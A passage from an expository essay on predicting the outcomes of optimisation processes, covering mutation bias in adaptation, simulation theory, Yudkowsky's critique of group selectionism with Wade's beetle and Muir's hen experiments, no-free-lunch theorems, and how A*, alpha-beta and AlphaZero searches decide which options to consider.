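If the population is instead a billion, with the same mutation rates per cell, about a hundred new copies of A and ten of B arise in every generation, so both are present almost from the start. Copies of B multiply faster, and after about a hundred generations they outnumber copies of A, although both are still very rare. After about three hundred generations, B makes up half the population and A only about 0.2%. The observer who predicted the fitter mutation is now almost certain to be right.

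Biologists call this competition *clonal interference*. It is strongest in organisms that reproduce asexually, because they cannot combine helpful mutations from different individuals by mating. Critics of Yampolsky and Stoltzfus argued that it would make mutation-biased adaptation rare, since many microbial populations are enormous.

Gomez, Bertram and Masel examined this objection in *Mutation bias can shape adaptation in large asexual populations experiencing clonal interference* (2020), using a model of two traits that adapt at the same time. Helpful mutations arise more often in one trait but give a larger advantage in the other. They found that the trait that would adapt faster on its own dominates, even if its mutations give smaller advantages, while the other more or less stalls.

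How much the mutation rate matters depends on what sets the speed of adaptation. When helpful mutations are rare, the number that succeed is proportional to the mutation rate times the advantage, and each success raises fitness by the advantage. Doubling the mutation rate therefore doubles the speed, while doubling the advantage quadruples it. When several mutations compete, selection matters much more. Gomez and colleagues calculated that mutation rates must then differ at least ten to twelve times as much as advantages for mutation to outweigh selection, and they found real cases that met this condition. If mutations are so frequent that their rate exceeds their advantage, the required factor falls back to two, even though competition is widespread.

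The supply of mutations still matters, contrary to what the critics concluded, although they were right that competition favours the fitter of two mutations when both are present from the start. To decide how much weight to give supply and fitness, anyone making a prediction needs at least a rough idea of the population size and the rate of useful mutations.

### Mutation rates and thousands of adaptive changes

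To see whether these effects occur outside a few chosen experiments, researchers have often looked at the ratio between two kinds of mutation. DNA has four letters, which form two chemically similar pairs, A with G and C with T. A *transition* swaps a letter for its partner, and a *transversion* swaps it for a letter from the other pair. If all swaps were equally likely, there would be one transition for every two transversions. In a wide range of species, transitions are two to four times as common as that.

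Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected protein changes that had apparently helped organisms adapt and had evolved independently more than once. The laboratory cases included 304 transitions and 83 transversions. The cases from nature, which ranged from insecticide resistance to echolocation, included 132 transitions and 99 transversions. Both ratios of transitions to transversions are far above one to two.

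Selection doesn't seem to explain the excess of transitions, as it would if they did less damage to proteins. Systematic measurements of fitness show hardly any difference between transitions and transversions among the most beneficial mutations. Drug-resistant tuberculosis provides even better evidence. A mutation that replaces the amino acid methionine with isoleucine can be one transition or either of two transversions. All three produce an identical protein, so selection on the protein can't favour one over another. Among resistant bacteria in one data set, the transition accounted for 88 cases and the two transversions together for only 49.

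Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, went further and used the rates of all six types of single-letter mutation. They sorted adaptive changes into 354 classes according to the three-letter DNA word that changed and the building block that resulted. Their model is

expected number of changes ∝ frequency of the word × (mutation rate)^β

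If β is 0, mutation rates do not affect which changes occur. If β is 1, a class of mutations that arises twice as often as another contributes twice as many adaptive changes. The mutation rates came from separate studies in which selection played little part.

| | Yeast | *E. coli* | Tuberculosis bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to | Salt, low glucose, rich food, lost genes | Temperature stress | Antibiotics |
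| Adaptive changes | 713 | 602 | 4,413 |
| β | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between prediction and result | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

All three values of β are close to 1. The tuberculosis estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.31 to 1.37, so the effect there could be well below proportional. The yeast and *E. coli* estimates are more precise. They are also more surprising, because both species often experience clonal interference in the laboratory.

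Some of the recorded changes in yeast and *E. coli* probably gave no benefit and spread only because they were on the same DNA as a change that did. Their frequencies would follow the mutation rates, which would exaggerate the result. Cano and colleagues estimated that these changes made up about 24% of the yeast data and 13% of the *E. coli* data. The effect would remain statistically significant unless the true figures were as high as about 65% and 44%.

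The correlations are less impressive. A β of 1 means that doubling a mutation rate doubles the expected number of changes. It doesn't mean that the model can identify which changes are useful. Only a handful of mutations protect the tuberculosis bacterium from any one drug, and a single change that confers resistance to isoniazid accounts for 445 of the 4,413 cases. Nobody could have predicted from mutation rates that this change would work. The researchers think that mutation bias is unlikely to predict changes at particular places in the genome. It predicts broad classes of change much better, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.93 when the model predicts only the six types of letter swap.

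Cano and colleagues also simulated evolution in populations with different mutation supplies (population size multiplied by mutation rate). β was close to 1 when the mutation supply was about 0.0001 and eventually fell to 0 as the supply rose. In their later review, they say most of the fall happened between mutation supplies of 0.01 and 1.

All three species reproduced with little or no mixing of genes and began with little genetic variety. Nobody yet knows whether mutation bias is equally important in sexual populations that already have plenty of variation. Fisher and Haldane had such populations in mind, and their argument may still be right about many animals and plants.

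### Paths to antibiotic resistance

A generator can restrict the outcome even if it produces every mutation equally often, because mutation usually changes a genome one step at a time. In 2006 the biologist Daniel Weinreich and three colleagues studied a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Five mutations in this gene together make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. A cell is extremely unlikely to acquire all five at once, so they have to accumulate in one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders.

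The team measured the resistance that each of the 32 combinations of the five mutations gives, and found that only 18 of the 120 paths increase resistance at every step. Each of the other 102 includes at least one step that leaves resistance unchanged or lowers it, because four of the five mutations don't increase resistance in some combinations. Many of the 18 were also very unlikely in practice.

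An observer who compared only the starting gene with the best one could predict the endpoint but would have no reason to prefer any of the 120 routes. An observer who also knew that mutations arise one at a time, and how the intermediate versions rank, could rule out 85% of the routes. Measured mutation rates could then help to choose among the rest.

Whether the supply of mutations can also change the endpoint depends on how mutations interact. If each mutation helps by the same amount whatever else is present, and the set of possible mutations is fixed, every path of increasing fitness eventually leads to the same best combination, so mutation bias affects the path but not the endpoint. If a mutation's effect depends on which others are present, there may be several fitness peaks, and an early mutation that arises often can commit a population to one of them.

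### Simple and symmetrical forms

Mutation changes genes, but selection acts on the forms that genes produce. Many genomes can produce the same form, and some forms are produced by far more genomes than others. Those forms turn up far more often, even if every genome is equally likely.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that the common forms are mostly the simple ones. They compare a genome to a computer program and mutation to a monkey at a keyboard. To type a thousand alternating zeros and ones directly, the monkey would have to hit a thousand correct keys. If what it types is run as a program, it needs only 21 correct keys, enough for an instruction to print "01" five hundred times. Outputs with short instructions are therefore vastly more likely to appear by accident. The same reasoning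 applies to a cluster of six identical protein units. A symmetrical cluster can reuse the same few sticky surfaces, whereas an irregular one needs more kinds of surface, and the genome must encode each of them.

The mathematical version sets an upper limit on how often a form p appears when genomes are chosen at random:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

Here K(p) measures the form's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on how genomes produce forms. For protein clusters, K(p) is the number of different kinds of surface required. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 0.75 and b = 0, every four additional kinds of surface reduce the limit by a factor of eight.

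They tested this with a computer model in which square tiles stick together to make flat shapes. Selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles, of which there are 13,079,255. Only 17 of these have the two highest grades of symmetry, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. Every 16-tile shape was equally fit, so selection cannot have caused the bias towards symmetry.

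That makes the cause clear, but it also makes the test an easy one for predictions based on supply. When millions of options tie for first place, something other than the ranking must determine which one is produced, as with the delivery planners' four equally fast routes. The authors report a similar pattern when they assigned fitness at random, and say that a strong enough bias in supply can outweigh differences in fitness.

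Among more than 34,000 known protein clusters, simple and symmetrical arrangements are heavily over-represented. Johnston and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias in which variants arise, although they concede that the close numerical match with their tile model is probably partly luck. Symmetry might also be useful in itself, for example by making a cluster more stable, and a count of existing clusters can't rule that out.

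RNA, a chain-like molecule that folds into shapes, gives a cleaner comparison. A chain of 30 units can fold in about three million ways, but a database of natural molecules contains only 17,603 of them. Researchers generated random chains, recorded how often each fold appeared, and compared this with its frequency in nature. The correlation was 0.71 for chains of 30 units, and 0.92 for chains of 100 units whose folds were grouped into broad shapes. These predictions use no information about what the molecules do.

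The pattern may extend beyond molecules. In a mathematical model of the yeast cell cycle, the behaviour of the natural version was both the simplest and the most likely to arise from random settings. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins bred on a computer as a toy model of development. According to the paper, clear evidence from the development of real bodies will be much harder to obtain. Johnston and colleagues mention a comparable bias in neural networks.

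### How long the best option takes to appear

The supply of variants can matter even where their ranking determines the final result. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998) studied a computer model in which strings of ones and zeros evolve. Each string is divided into blocks, and its fitness rises by one each time the next block from the left becomes all ones. With eight blocks of eight digits, strings that reach each fitness level are 256 times rarer than strings that reach the level below.

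The best string is obviously all ones, and there is no lesser peak where the population could get stuck. But the population's average fitness stays level for long periods while mutation changes digits that don't yet affect fitness. Then one string happens to complete the next block, and its descendants take over. A population of 200 tested about 500,000 strings on average before finding the best one, though some runs needed fewer than 100,000 and others well over a million. Predicting what the population will look like after a given number of generations therefore depends on knowing how quickly mutation finds each improvement.

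In one run, the population found the best string but never held on to it. The string had four blocks of ten digits, and each digit had a 1.4% chance of being copied wrongly, so about 43% of copies contained at least one error. Haldane had allowed for this case, in which mutation is frequent enough to oppose selection directly.

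## Predicting the result from what one would do oneself

Measuring a generator takes time and equipment, and for many processes nobody has done it. But every observer's own mind is an optimisation process, and they can project by using it as a stand-in for the process they want to predict. People constantly do this with each other and are often right. Philosophers and psychologists have defended the habit in two different ways.

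### Simulating another mind

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed *simulation theory*, which Alvin Goldman developed three years later. Simulation theorists think that people often predict what someone will do by imagining that they have that person's beliefs and aims, using their own decision-making to choose what to do, and treating the choice as a prediction instead of acting on it. They consider this simpler than the usual explanation at the time, which was that people predict each other by applying a theory made up of many mostly unspoken rules about how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

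Goldman borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men share a ride to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his left late, only five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked which man would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second. Goldman doubted that they all knew a rule about near misses. He thought it more likely that they had imagined being each man and noticed which situation felt worse.

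Simulation requires very little knowledge. To predict what a colleague will answer when someone asks for 27 × 4, you work out the answer yourself. You don't need to know how the colleague does arithmetic, or even how you do it.

Goldman held that this works only if the observer starts from the same beliefs and aims as the other person, or ones similar in the relevant respects, and turns them into a decision by a similar process. An observer can often match the beliefs and aims by considering what the other person knows and wants. A difference in the process is harder to correct, because the observer runs the simulation on their own mind. Gordon mentioned chess players who picture the board from the opponent's side and ask what they would play there. This is sensible between equals, but a club player who tries it against Deep Blue will find the move that a club player would make with Deep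 Blue's pieces.

### A sample of one

The other defence is statistical, and began as a reply to an accusation of bias. In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Greene and House reported in *The “False Consensus Effect”* that people who choose a response tend to think it is more common than people who don't choose it. In one study they asked students to walk round campus wearing a sandwich board. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would do the same, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one had to be wrong.

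The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that they could be wrong without having reasoned badly. A student who has just agreed to wear the board has seen one person's decision and knows that it was yes. A student who refused has seen one no. Suppose that beforehand each of them considered every possible percentage equally likely. Probability theory then gives the estimate they should reach:

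expected share who agree = (number seen to agree + 1) ÷ (number seen + 2)

A student who knows only that they themselves agreed should expect two-thirds of students to agree, and one who knows only that they themselves refused should expect one-third to agree. The estimates of 62% and 33% are close to these figures.

Dawes (1999) later explained this through correlation. If most people would wear the board, any one person probably would too. Correlation works in both directions, so one person's agreement is also evidence that most people would agree, even when that person is oneself.

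By the same formula, one's own choice should quickly matter less as one learns what others chose. If a student knows that 10 of 20 others agreed, their own decision should move the estimate only to 52% if they agreed or 48% if they refused. In practice, people still give their own answer more weight than a stranger's, even when experimenters have told them what many strangers answered.

A sample is also informative only about the population it comes from. A student's own choice is a sample of one from the students at that university, and perhaps from people in general, but not from wasps or chess programs. Dawes's argument therefore depends on much the same condition as Goldman's. Something must make the observer's choice and the other process's choice tend to agree, such as the nearly identical brains that two people inherit. We need evidence to judge how closely a given process resembles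 human thought, and people's limited access to their own mental processes makes the comparison harder.

### The argument of *Anthropomorphic Optimism*

Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes what goes wrong when someone projects without that similarity. He first argues that an efficient brain goes straight to options that rank high by its own standard and doesn't form most of the others. In his example, a tribe expects to run short of food. Someone might well suggest that each couple should stop at one child, but nobody suggests that everyone should hop on one leg or chew off their own toes. Psychologists have since run experiments on which options come to mind.

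Everyone in the tribe could also have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's, especially the girls. This is so bad by human standards that it never occurs to anyone. Natural selection would still favour it, because genes that made their carriers breed freely and eat their neighbours' young would quickly replace genes for holding back. The option that another process favours most could therefore be one that a human brain never generates.

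Even someone who knows that evolution isn't kind, and that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, can still make a bad prediction, because they rank only the options they think of. If they think only of "breed less" and "starve", they will get the wrong answer even if they rank those two correctly. Hamilton avoided this problem in his work on sex ratios because every possible brood lies between no sons and all sons, so he couldn't leave one out. There is no such scale for the ways a population might come to match its food supply.

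Yudkowsky ends his argument by explaining why projection is hard to spot. People seldom justify a prediction about evolution by saying that they would do the same thing themselves. If told that evolution doesn't work the way they do, they usually keep the prediction and find a reason why natural selection would reach the same result by its own standard. He had heard similar replies in conversations about artificial intelligence. He suggests that humans evolved this habit through politics, where people benefited from arguing, and sincerely believing, that their preferred policy served everybody's goals.

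That last suggestion is a guess about human evolution, and the rest of the argument does not need it. The charge of hidden projection is also too easy to make, because a critic can bring it against anyone who predicts a pleasant outcome, whatever reasons they give. Yudkowsky partly answered this in an earlier essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, where he wrote that it should be possible to weigh the evidence for an answer neutrally even if a lunatic suggests it. The predictions of the biologists he criticised should also be judged on the evidence.

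### Wynne-Edwards and Williams

The best known of them was the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards. In a 1962 book, he argued that animals keep their numbers in balance with their food. He thought that when birds flock or display together, for example, they learn how crowded the area is, and that in crowded years some of them refrain from breeding. Groups without this restraint would eat all their food and die out, and restrained groups would spread into the empty territory. Biologists call this process *group selection*.

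One of Wynne-Edwards's main analogies was overfishing. Fishing fleets that compete without agreed limits eventually ruin their own catch, and he thought that animals must have evolved something that limits them as an agreement would. This looks like projection, since it begins with what sensible people would do. But he also proposed a mechanism and collected a great deal of field evidence to support it, so his critics had to show that the mechanism failed.

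The American biologist George Williams did the most to persuade them that it did, in a 1966 book. He argued that biologists should not credit a trait to group selection if selection among individuals would explain it. For example, a bird that seems to be holding back by laying four eggs when it could lay eight may be having as many surviving offspring as it can. If 70% of chicks from four large eggs survive, and only 30% from eight small ones, the smaller clutch leaves an average of 2.8 surviving chicks and the larger one 2.4.

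Real restraint has a further problem, which Sterelny, in *Return of the group*, calls a deep one for Wynne-Edwards's picture. When some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave uneaten do not go only to other restrained foxes. The unrestrained foxes in the same group eat them too, and have more cubs to pass on their genes. Restraint can spread only if enough of its benefit goes to other animals that carry it. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition as

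C/B < FST

where C is the cost to the restrained animal, B is the benefit to others, and FST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours that benefit. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours gain four between them, their average relatedness has to be above 0.25, which is about that of half-siblings.

The essay also cites a simulation that shows how narrow the conditions favouring restraint can be. Restraint reduces an animal's reproductive success by 3%, and a group of only restrained animals does twice as well as a group with none. Each group has 25 members, and animals from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Under these conditions both types persist. If the group size doubles to 50, or the reduction doubles to 6%, restraint disappears. Halving the benefit to the group leaves few restrained animals or none. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin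 Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar requirements, including little migration, small groups of close relatives and the extinction of whole groups, and notes that most biologists think the combination is very rare.

Yudkowsky says that fieldwork settled the question, because predators did not restrain their breeding and their populations often crashed, though he admits he forgot which species the biologists were arguing about. Williams had proposed a more precise test. A group grows faster if most of its members are female, so he expected group selection to produce an excess of daughters. He found no convincing case of this. A year later, Hamilton published his work on wasps with mostly female broods. Supporters of group selection have since cited those wasps as evidence, because a patch that produces more daughters sends out more mothers to found new patches.

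### Wade's flour beetles

In the 1970s the American biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory. He used the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, a pest that can spend its whole life in a container of flour. For each treatment, he started 48 populations with 16 adults each and counted each population after 37 days. He then founded new populations of 16 adults each and repeated the process.

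The treatments differed in where the founders came from. In one, Wade took them from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control treatment, every population supplied the founders of its own successor. No population could then leave more descendants than another, so selection could act only among the individuals within each one. In another treatment, Wade chose the parent populations at random to see what chance extinctions would do.

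The populations changed within three or four rounds. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations fell from averages above 200 to about 50.

Nobody had selected the control populations for small size, so the fall must have come mainly from selection within them. Cannibalism probably contributed. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* lists two benefits to a cannibal, a nutritious meal and fewer competitors, and several costs, including disease and injury. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs can therefore do well while its population shrinks. Individual selection reinforced group selection in the populations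 that Wade selected for small size but opposed it in those he selected for large size, where group selection kept the numbers more than three times as high as in the controls.

### The popular version

Yudkowsky tells only the first half of this story. In his version, Wade selected insects for small populations, and the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", instead of restraining their breeding. He considers this obvious in retrospect and thinks the group selectionists missed it because they wanted nature to be harmonious.

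Cannibalism did increase in the populations that Wade selected for small size, so the main claim is right. But Goldsby and colleagues report that it decreased in those selected for large size. Beetles there gave up a behaviour that benefits the individual, which made the group larger. This is restraint, though not the restraint in breeding that Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Someone who expected group selection to make animals treat each other better would have been right about half of the experiment.

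Wade attributed the differences between his populations to changes in fecundity, development time and body weight as well as in cannibalism. If the beetles selected for small numbers laid fewer eggs as well as eating each other's, they were doing roughly what Yudkowsky says they did not do. Beetles that lay fewer eggs lose out within any one population, but some sets of 16 founders will contain more of them by chance, and Wade's procedure would then have favoured those populations. Wade also counted adults on a fixed day, so a population whose young matured late would have scored as small even without cannibalism.

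The detail about female larvae is doubtful. Yudkowsky's only reference for it is Wade's first paper on the experiment, from 1976, whose summary mentions cannibalism without singling out females. Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest*, a 2026 account of a review that Wade co-wrote, mentions only the cannibalism of eggs. Researchers usually wait until flour beetles pupate to tell the sexes apart, though the beetles themselves may be able to do so earlier. In a closely related species, females are important as the eaters. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* found that a small dose of an insecticidal powder made populations grow, largely because adult females ate fewer eggs. Selection for small populations might well favour eating females, since they lay the next generation's eggs, but that is only a reason to look for the effect,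 not evidence that it occurred.

A reader of Yudkowsky's posts raised a different objection in a comment headed *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*. The reader argued that the beetles prove group selection works, because the group only needs to keep its numbers low enough not to exhaust its food, however it does so. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had not denied group selection in general, and that the original idea concerned genes that harm the individual and help the group. Both have a point. Wade's experiment shows that group selection can change a population, but also that knowing the population will shrink isn't enough to predict how.

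It is less clear that human squeamishness explains why nobody mentioned cannibalism. Wynne-Edwards was mostly writing about birds, whereas biologists had known for decades that flour beetles eat their own eggs. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes strains of the related species with high and low rates of cannibalism that have stayed different for more than twenty years without further selection. Yudkowsky assumed that mutations for cannibalism and for restrained breeding were about equally simple, but in these beetles selection only had to make an existing habit more or less common. A beetle specialist could have predicted the result by looking at what the beetles already did, as in the second view. To test Yudkowsky's explanation fairly, someone would have to collect written predictions from biologists before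 they learned the outcome.

### Hens and other surprises

Poultry breeding is a cleaner example of an option that people overlook. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes two ways that William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that would lay more eggs when housed together in cages. Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and separately from all the hens in the most productive cages.

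Egg production fell under the first method, although most people would expect it to work better because it avoids breeding from poor layers that happen to live with good ones. A hen can become the best layer in her cage by laying more eggs or by attacking the others until they lay fewer, and this method selected for both. After six generations the hens were plucking and killing each other. Breeding from whole cages produced peaceful hens and increased egg production by 160%, in six generations according to Wilson and five according to Binghamton University.

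The hens fit Yudkowsky's argument better than the beetles do. A sensible person would try breeding from the best layer, and this fails because of an option the person wasn't considering. Other experiments have gone wrong in the same way. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that breeding from individual plants with large leaves produced descendants with smaller leaves, and that breeding from individual beetles that were more likely to leave their population produced beetles that left less often. In both cases the trait depended on how individuals affected each other.

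Some biologists replied that the caged hens were sisters, so Muir had really demonstrated selection for helping relatives. Wilson answers that the hens were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain why the results differed. He accepts that kinship helped, because putting sisters together concentrated aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful ones in others, which increased the differences between cages that selection could act on.

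### How much the experiments support group selection

Other experiments had results similar to Muir's and Wade's. Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments with Lori Stevens in 1997 and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every one, even where selection within groups opposed it. Goodnight expected the review to change his colleagues' minds and was disappointed that it had almost no effect.

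Wilson thinks that earlier mathematical models underestimated group selection because they assumed that single genes code directly for selfishness or altruism. Under that assumption, groups with many founders are nearly identical, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Real groups that start out similar can become very different. Wilson and William Swenson added six grams of the same well-blended living soil to each of several pots of sterilised soil, then grew plants in them. The microbes developed differently enough from pot to pot to affect how well the plants grew. When Wilson and Swenson repeatedly started new pots with soil from under the largest plants or from under the smallest, the two lines diverged.

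These results weaken the claim that group selection hardly ever works, but they don't revive Wynne-Edwards's prediction. The experimenter decides which groups reproduce and how often. Wade replaced whole populations every 37 days, and few wild animals face selection that severe. An experiment can also fail to produce the intended change. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, used a similar design with groups of five *Nasonia* wasps and selected for larger populations. Dimond expected the wasps to respond because Wade's beetles had. The populations did not grow, but their sex ratio changed.

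Evidence from the wild is more relevant to Wynne-Edwards, and there is now a fair amount of it. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies that support *multilevel selection*, the modern name for selection that acts on individuals and groups at once. Of these, 180 were laboratory experiments and 100 took place in natural settings. In the 25 studies that measured both with the same statistical method, selection on individuals and selection on groups were comparable in strength.

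The total is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Marín and colleagues count a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if selection between groups was not the stronger. They also excluded 166 papers that described group selection as only a possible explanation, so the claims in the remaining papers are firmer. The review is a reason to include effects on the group when predicting how an animal will evolve, but the size of those effects has to come from measurements of that species.

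### Cannibalism in moths

In *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (2021), Boots, Childs and colleagues tested a calculation of this kind on cannibalism, which Yudkowsky treats as typical of natural selection's indifference to human preferences. Larvae of the Indian meal moth live inside their food and often eat each other. But a larva that eats a sibling destroys copies of its own genes, so theorists had predicted that cannibalism would decline where larvae can't move far, because their neighbours are more likely to be siblings.

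Local interactions favour restraint only if the surviving relatives have somewhere to go, such as empty spaces nearby. Animals that stay close to their relatives also compete with them for food and space, and in some early models this competition exactly cancelled the benefit of sparing them.

Boots and colleagues varied how far larvae could move by using glycerol to change the stiffness of their food, which didn't noticeably affect how the larvae grew. Larvae in the stiffest food moved less than half as far on average as those in the runniest. The researchers kept three populations on each of five consistencies for about ten generations. They then raised descendants of all 15 populations on the same standard food, so that any difference in behaviour would be inherited. They put these larvae together in pairs and checked after four hours whether one had eaten the other. Cannibalism was less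 common in larvae from populations that had evolved in stiffer food, and a trend that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred experiments.

With only 15 populations, the evidence is fairly thin. When the researchers left out any one of the five food consistencies, the trend was no longer statistically significant, although its slope stayed about the same. The populations in the stiffest food were also less dense, so weaker competition might account for part of the difference there. Still, theorists published the prediction before anyone ran the experiment, and they reached it by working out how many copies of a cannibal's genes would survive in its siblings.

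## Which options planners and people consider

Yudkowsky thought the tribe that never considers eating its children was behaving as an efficient mind should, by going straight to good options without generating bad ones. If another capable search skips only options that could not have won, it ends where a complete search would have, and an observer who knows the ranking of options can ignore the skipping. But a search that skips options because they look bad may miss the best one, so the observer also needs to know how the search evaluates them.

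### Why a search must concentrate

No practical search can cover every option. If a van passes a hundred junctions with two choices at each, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, and one more junction would double that. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering 1.8 billion final positions. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion.

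A search therefore has to concentrate on the options most likely to be good, so it needs a way to identify them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no way of identifying them works for every problem. Their result covers methods that learn about options only by examining them one at a time. Averaged over all possible problems, any two such methods do equally well by any measure based on the scores they find.

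Suppose, for example, that there are three options and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. Whichever option a method examines first is good in four of them. If that option is bad, four problems remain, and whichever option the method examines next is good in two of those. Examining two options therefore finds a good one in six of the eight problems, whatever the order. The options already examined give no information about the rest, because for every problem in which an unexamined option is good, there is another with the same results so far in which that option is bad.

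The theorem has some odd consequences. Someone searching for the highest point in a landscape does no better on average by walking uphill than by walking downhill, and no method beats picking points at random. The average is over every conceivable landscape, though, and in nearly all of these the height of one point has nothing to do with the height of the next. Real hills aren't like that. Wolpert and Macready write a method's expected performance as a sum over problems:

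expected performance = sum of (probability of each problem × performance on that problem)

A method does well if it performs best on the problems that are most likely to come up, in which case it is described as "aligned" with them. Structure in the problems helps only if the method reflects it, as walking uphill does when nearby points have similar heights.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods tie on a set of problems. Each problem must be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among the options must always produce another problem in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. The van's routes don't meet it. Shuffling the travel times of all 1,024 routes could assign 20 minutes to one route and three hours to another that shares nine of its ten roads, and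 hardly any road network would produce those times.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that Wolpert and others took the theorem to mean that a search method should be tailored to its problem. They rejected the reading, which some people hold, that designing good search methods is pointless. Designers tailor their methods even when they don't mean to. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), anyone who designs a search method assumes that some problems are likelier than others, usually without stating the assumption. An observer who can work out that assumption has a good idea of which options the method will neglect.

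### Skipping what cannot win

Some methods use the cost of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of options at once, as route planners do. Wolpert and Macready exclude these methods from their theorem, so its limits don't apply to them.

A*, which three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968, is the standard example. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

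time so far + estimated time to go

The estimate might be the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest speed limit, which is never more than the true time. Suppose the van can leave its depot by two roads. One reaches junction A in 5 minutes, with an estimated 10 to go, and the other reaches junction B in 4 minutes, with an estimated 18 to go. The totals are 15 and 22 minutes, so A* extends the route through A, although the van can reach B sooner.

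One road from A leads to junction C, with 11 minutes so far and an estimated 5 to go. Another leads to junction D, with 8 so far and an estimated 12 to go. The route through C has the lowest total, 16, so A* extends it next and reaches the shop after 17 minutes. The unfinished routes have totals of 20 and 22. Because the estimates are never too high, no route through B or D can take less than 20 minutes, so the program stops. There may be thousands of routes through B, but the program has looked at only the first road of each.

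This guarantee depends on the estimates never being too high. If the drive from B takes only 10 minutes after a new motorway opens, but the program still estimates 18, A* returns the 17-minute route even though the fastest now takes 14. The program cannot detect the error because it never extends the route through B.

Chess programs need a different method because an opponent chooses every second move. Suppose a program has calculated that moving its knight leads to at least a draw. It then examines a bishop move and finds that the first reply it checks lets the opponent take its queen for nothing. The program can skip the other 34 replies, because the opponent would still take the queen even if all of them were harmless. This method, called *alpha-beta search*, always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would choose.

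The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In 1975 the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the best case, in which the program always looks at the strongest move first. With 35 moves in each position and a search six moves deep, it then evaluates 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 final positions instead of 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion. In the worst order it saves nothing. No program can order moves perfectly without already knowing the best ones, but a rough guess helps a great deal. For example, captures often refute a mistake, so programs try them early.

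Even in the best case, alpha-beta search examines all 35 first moves, including the terrible ones, because it must find a good reply to a move to prove that the move is worse than the best so far. It spends only as long on a bad move as it takes to rule it out. Two programs that score positions the same way and search to the same depth will choose equally good moves, even if one examines 20,000 times as many positions.

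### Skipping what looks bad

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and its search has no such guarantee. A neural network looks at each position and produces two things, an estimate of who will win and a probability for each legal move, which reflects how often the search has ended up preferring moves like it in the past. The search then repeatedly works its way down from the current position, and at each point follows the move with the highest value of

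Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines the search has tried after that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is how many times the search has passed through the position, and n is how many times it has tried the move. The constant c sets how much weight the second part gets. A move scores well if it has turned out well so far, or if the network favours it and the search has not tried it much.

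Suppose c is 1, an untried move has a Q of 0, and the network gives a 50% probability to a move that keeps averaging 0.2. A second move with a probability of 5% is first tried after about 33 visits to the position, and one with a probability of 0.1% after about 41,000. Near the top of the search tree, that many visits may take only a second or so. Most positions further down get far fewer, so AlphaZero never tries the 0.1% move there, even if it is a brilliant sacrifice.

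To guard against this danger, DeepMind added random noise during training to the network's probabilities for the first move of each search. This was meant to make the program sometimes try moves it had dismissed, so that it could learn if it had been wrong.

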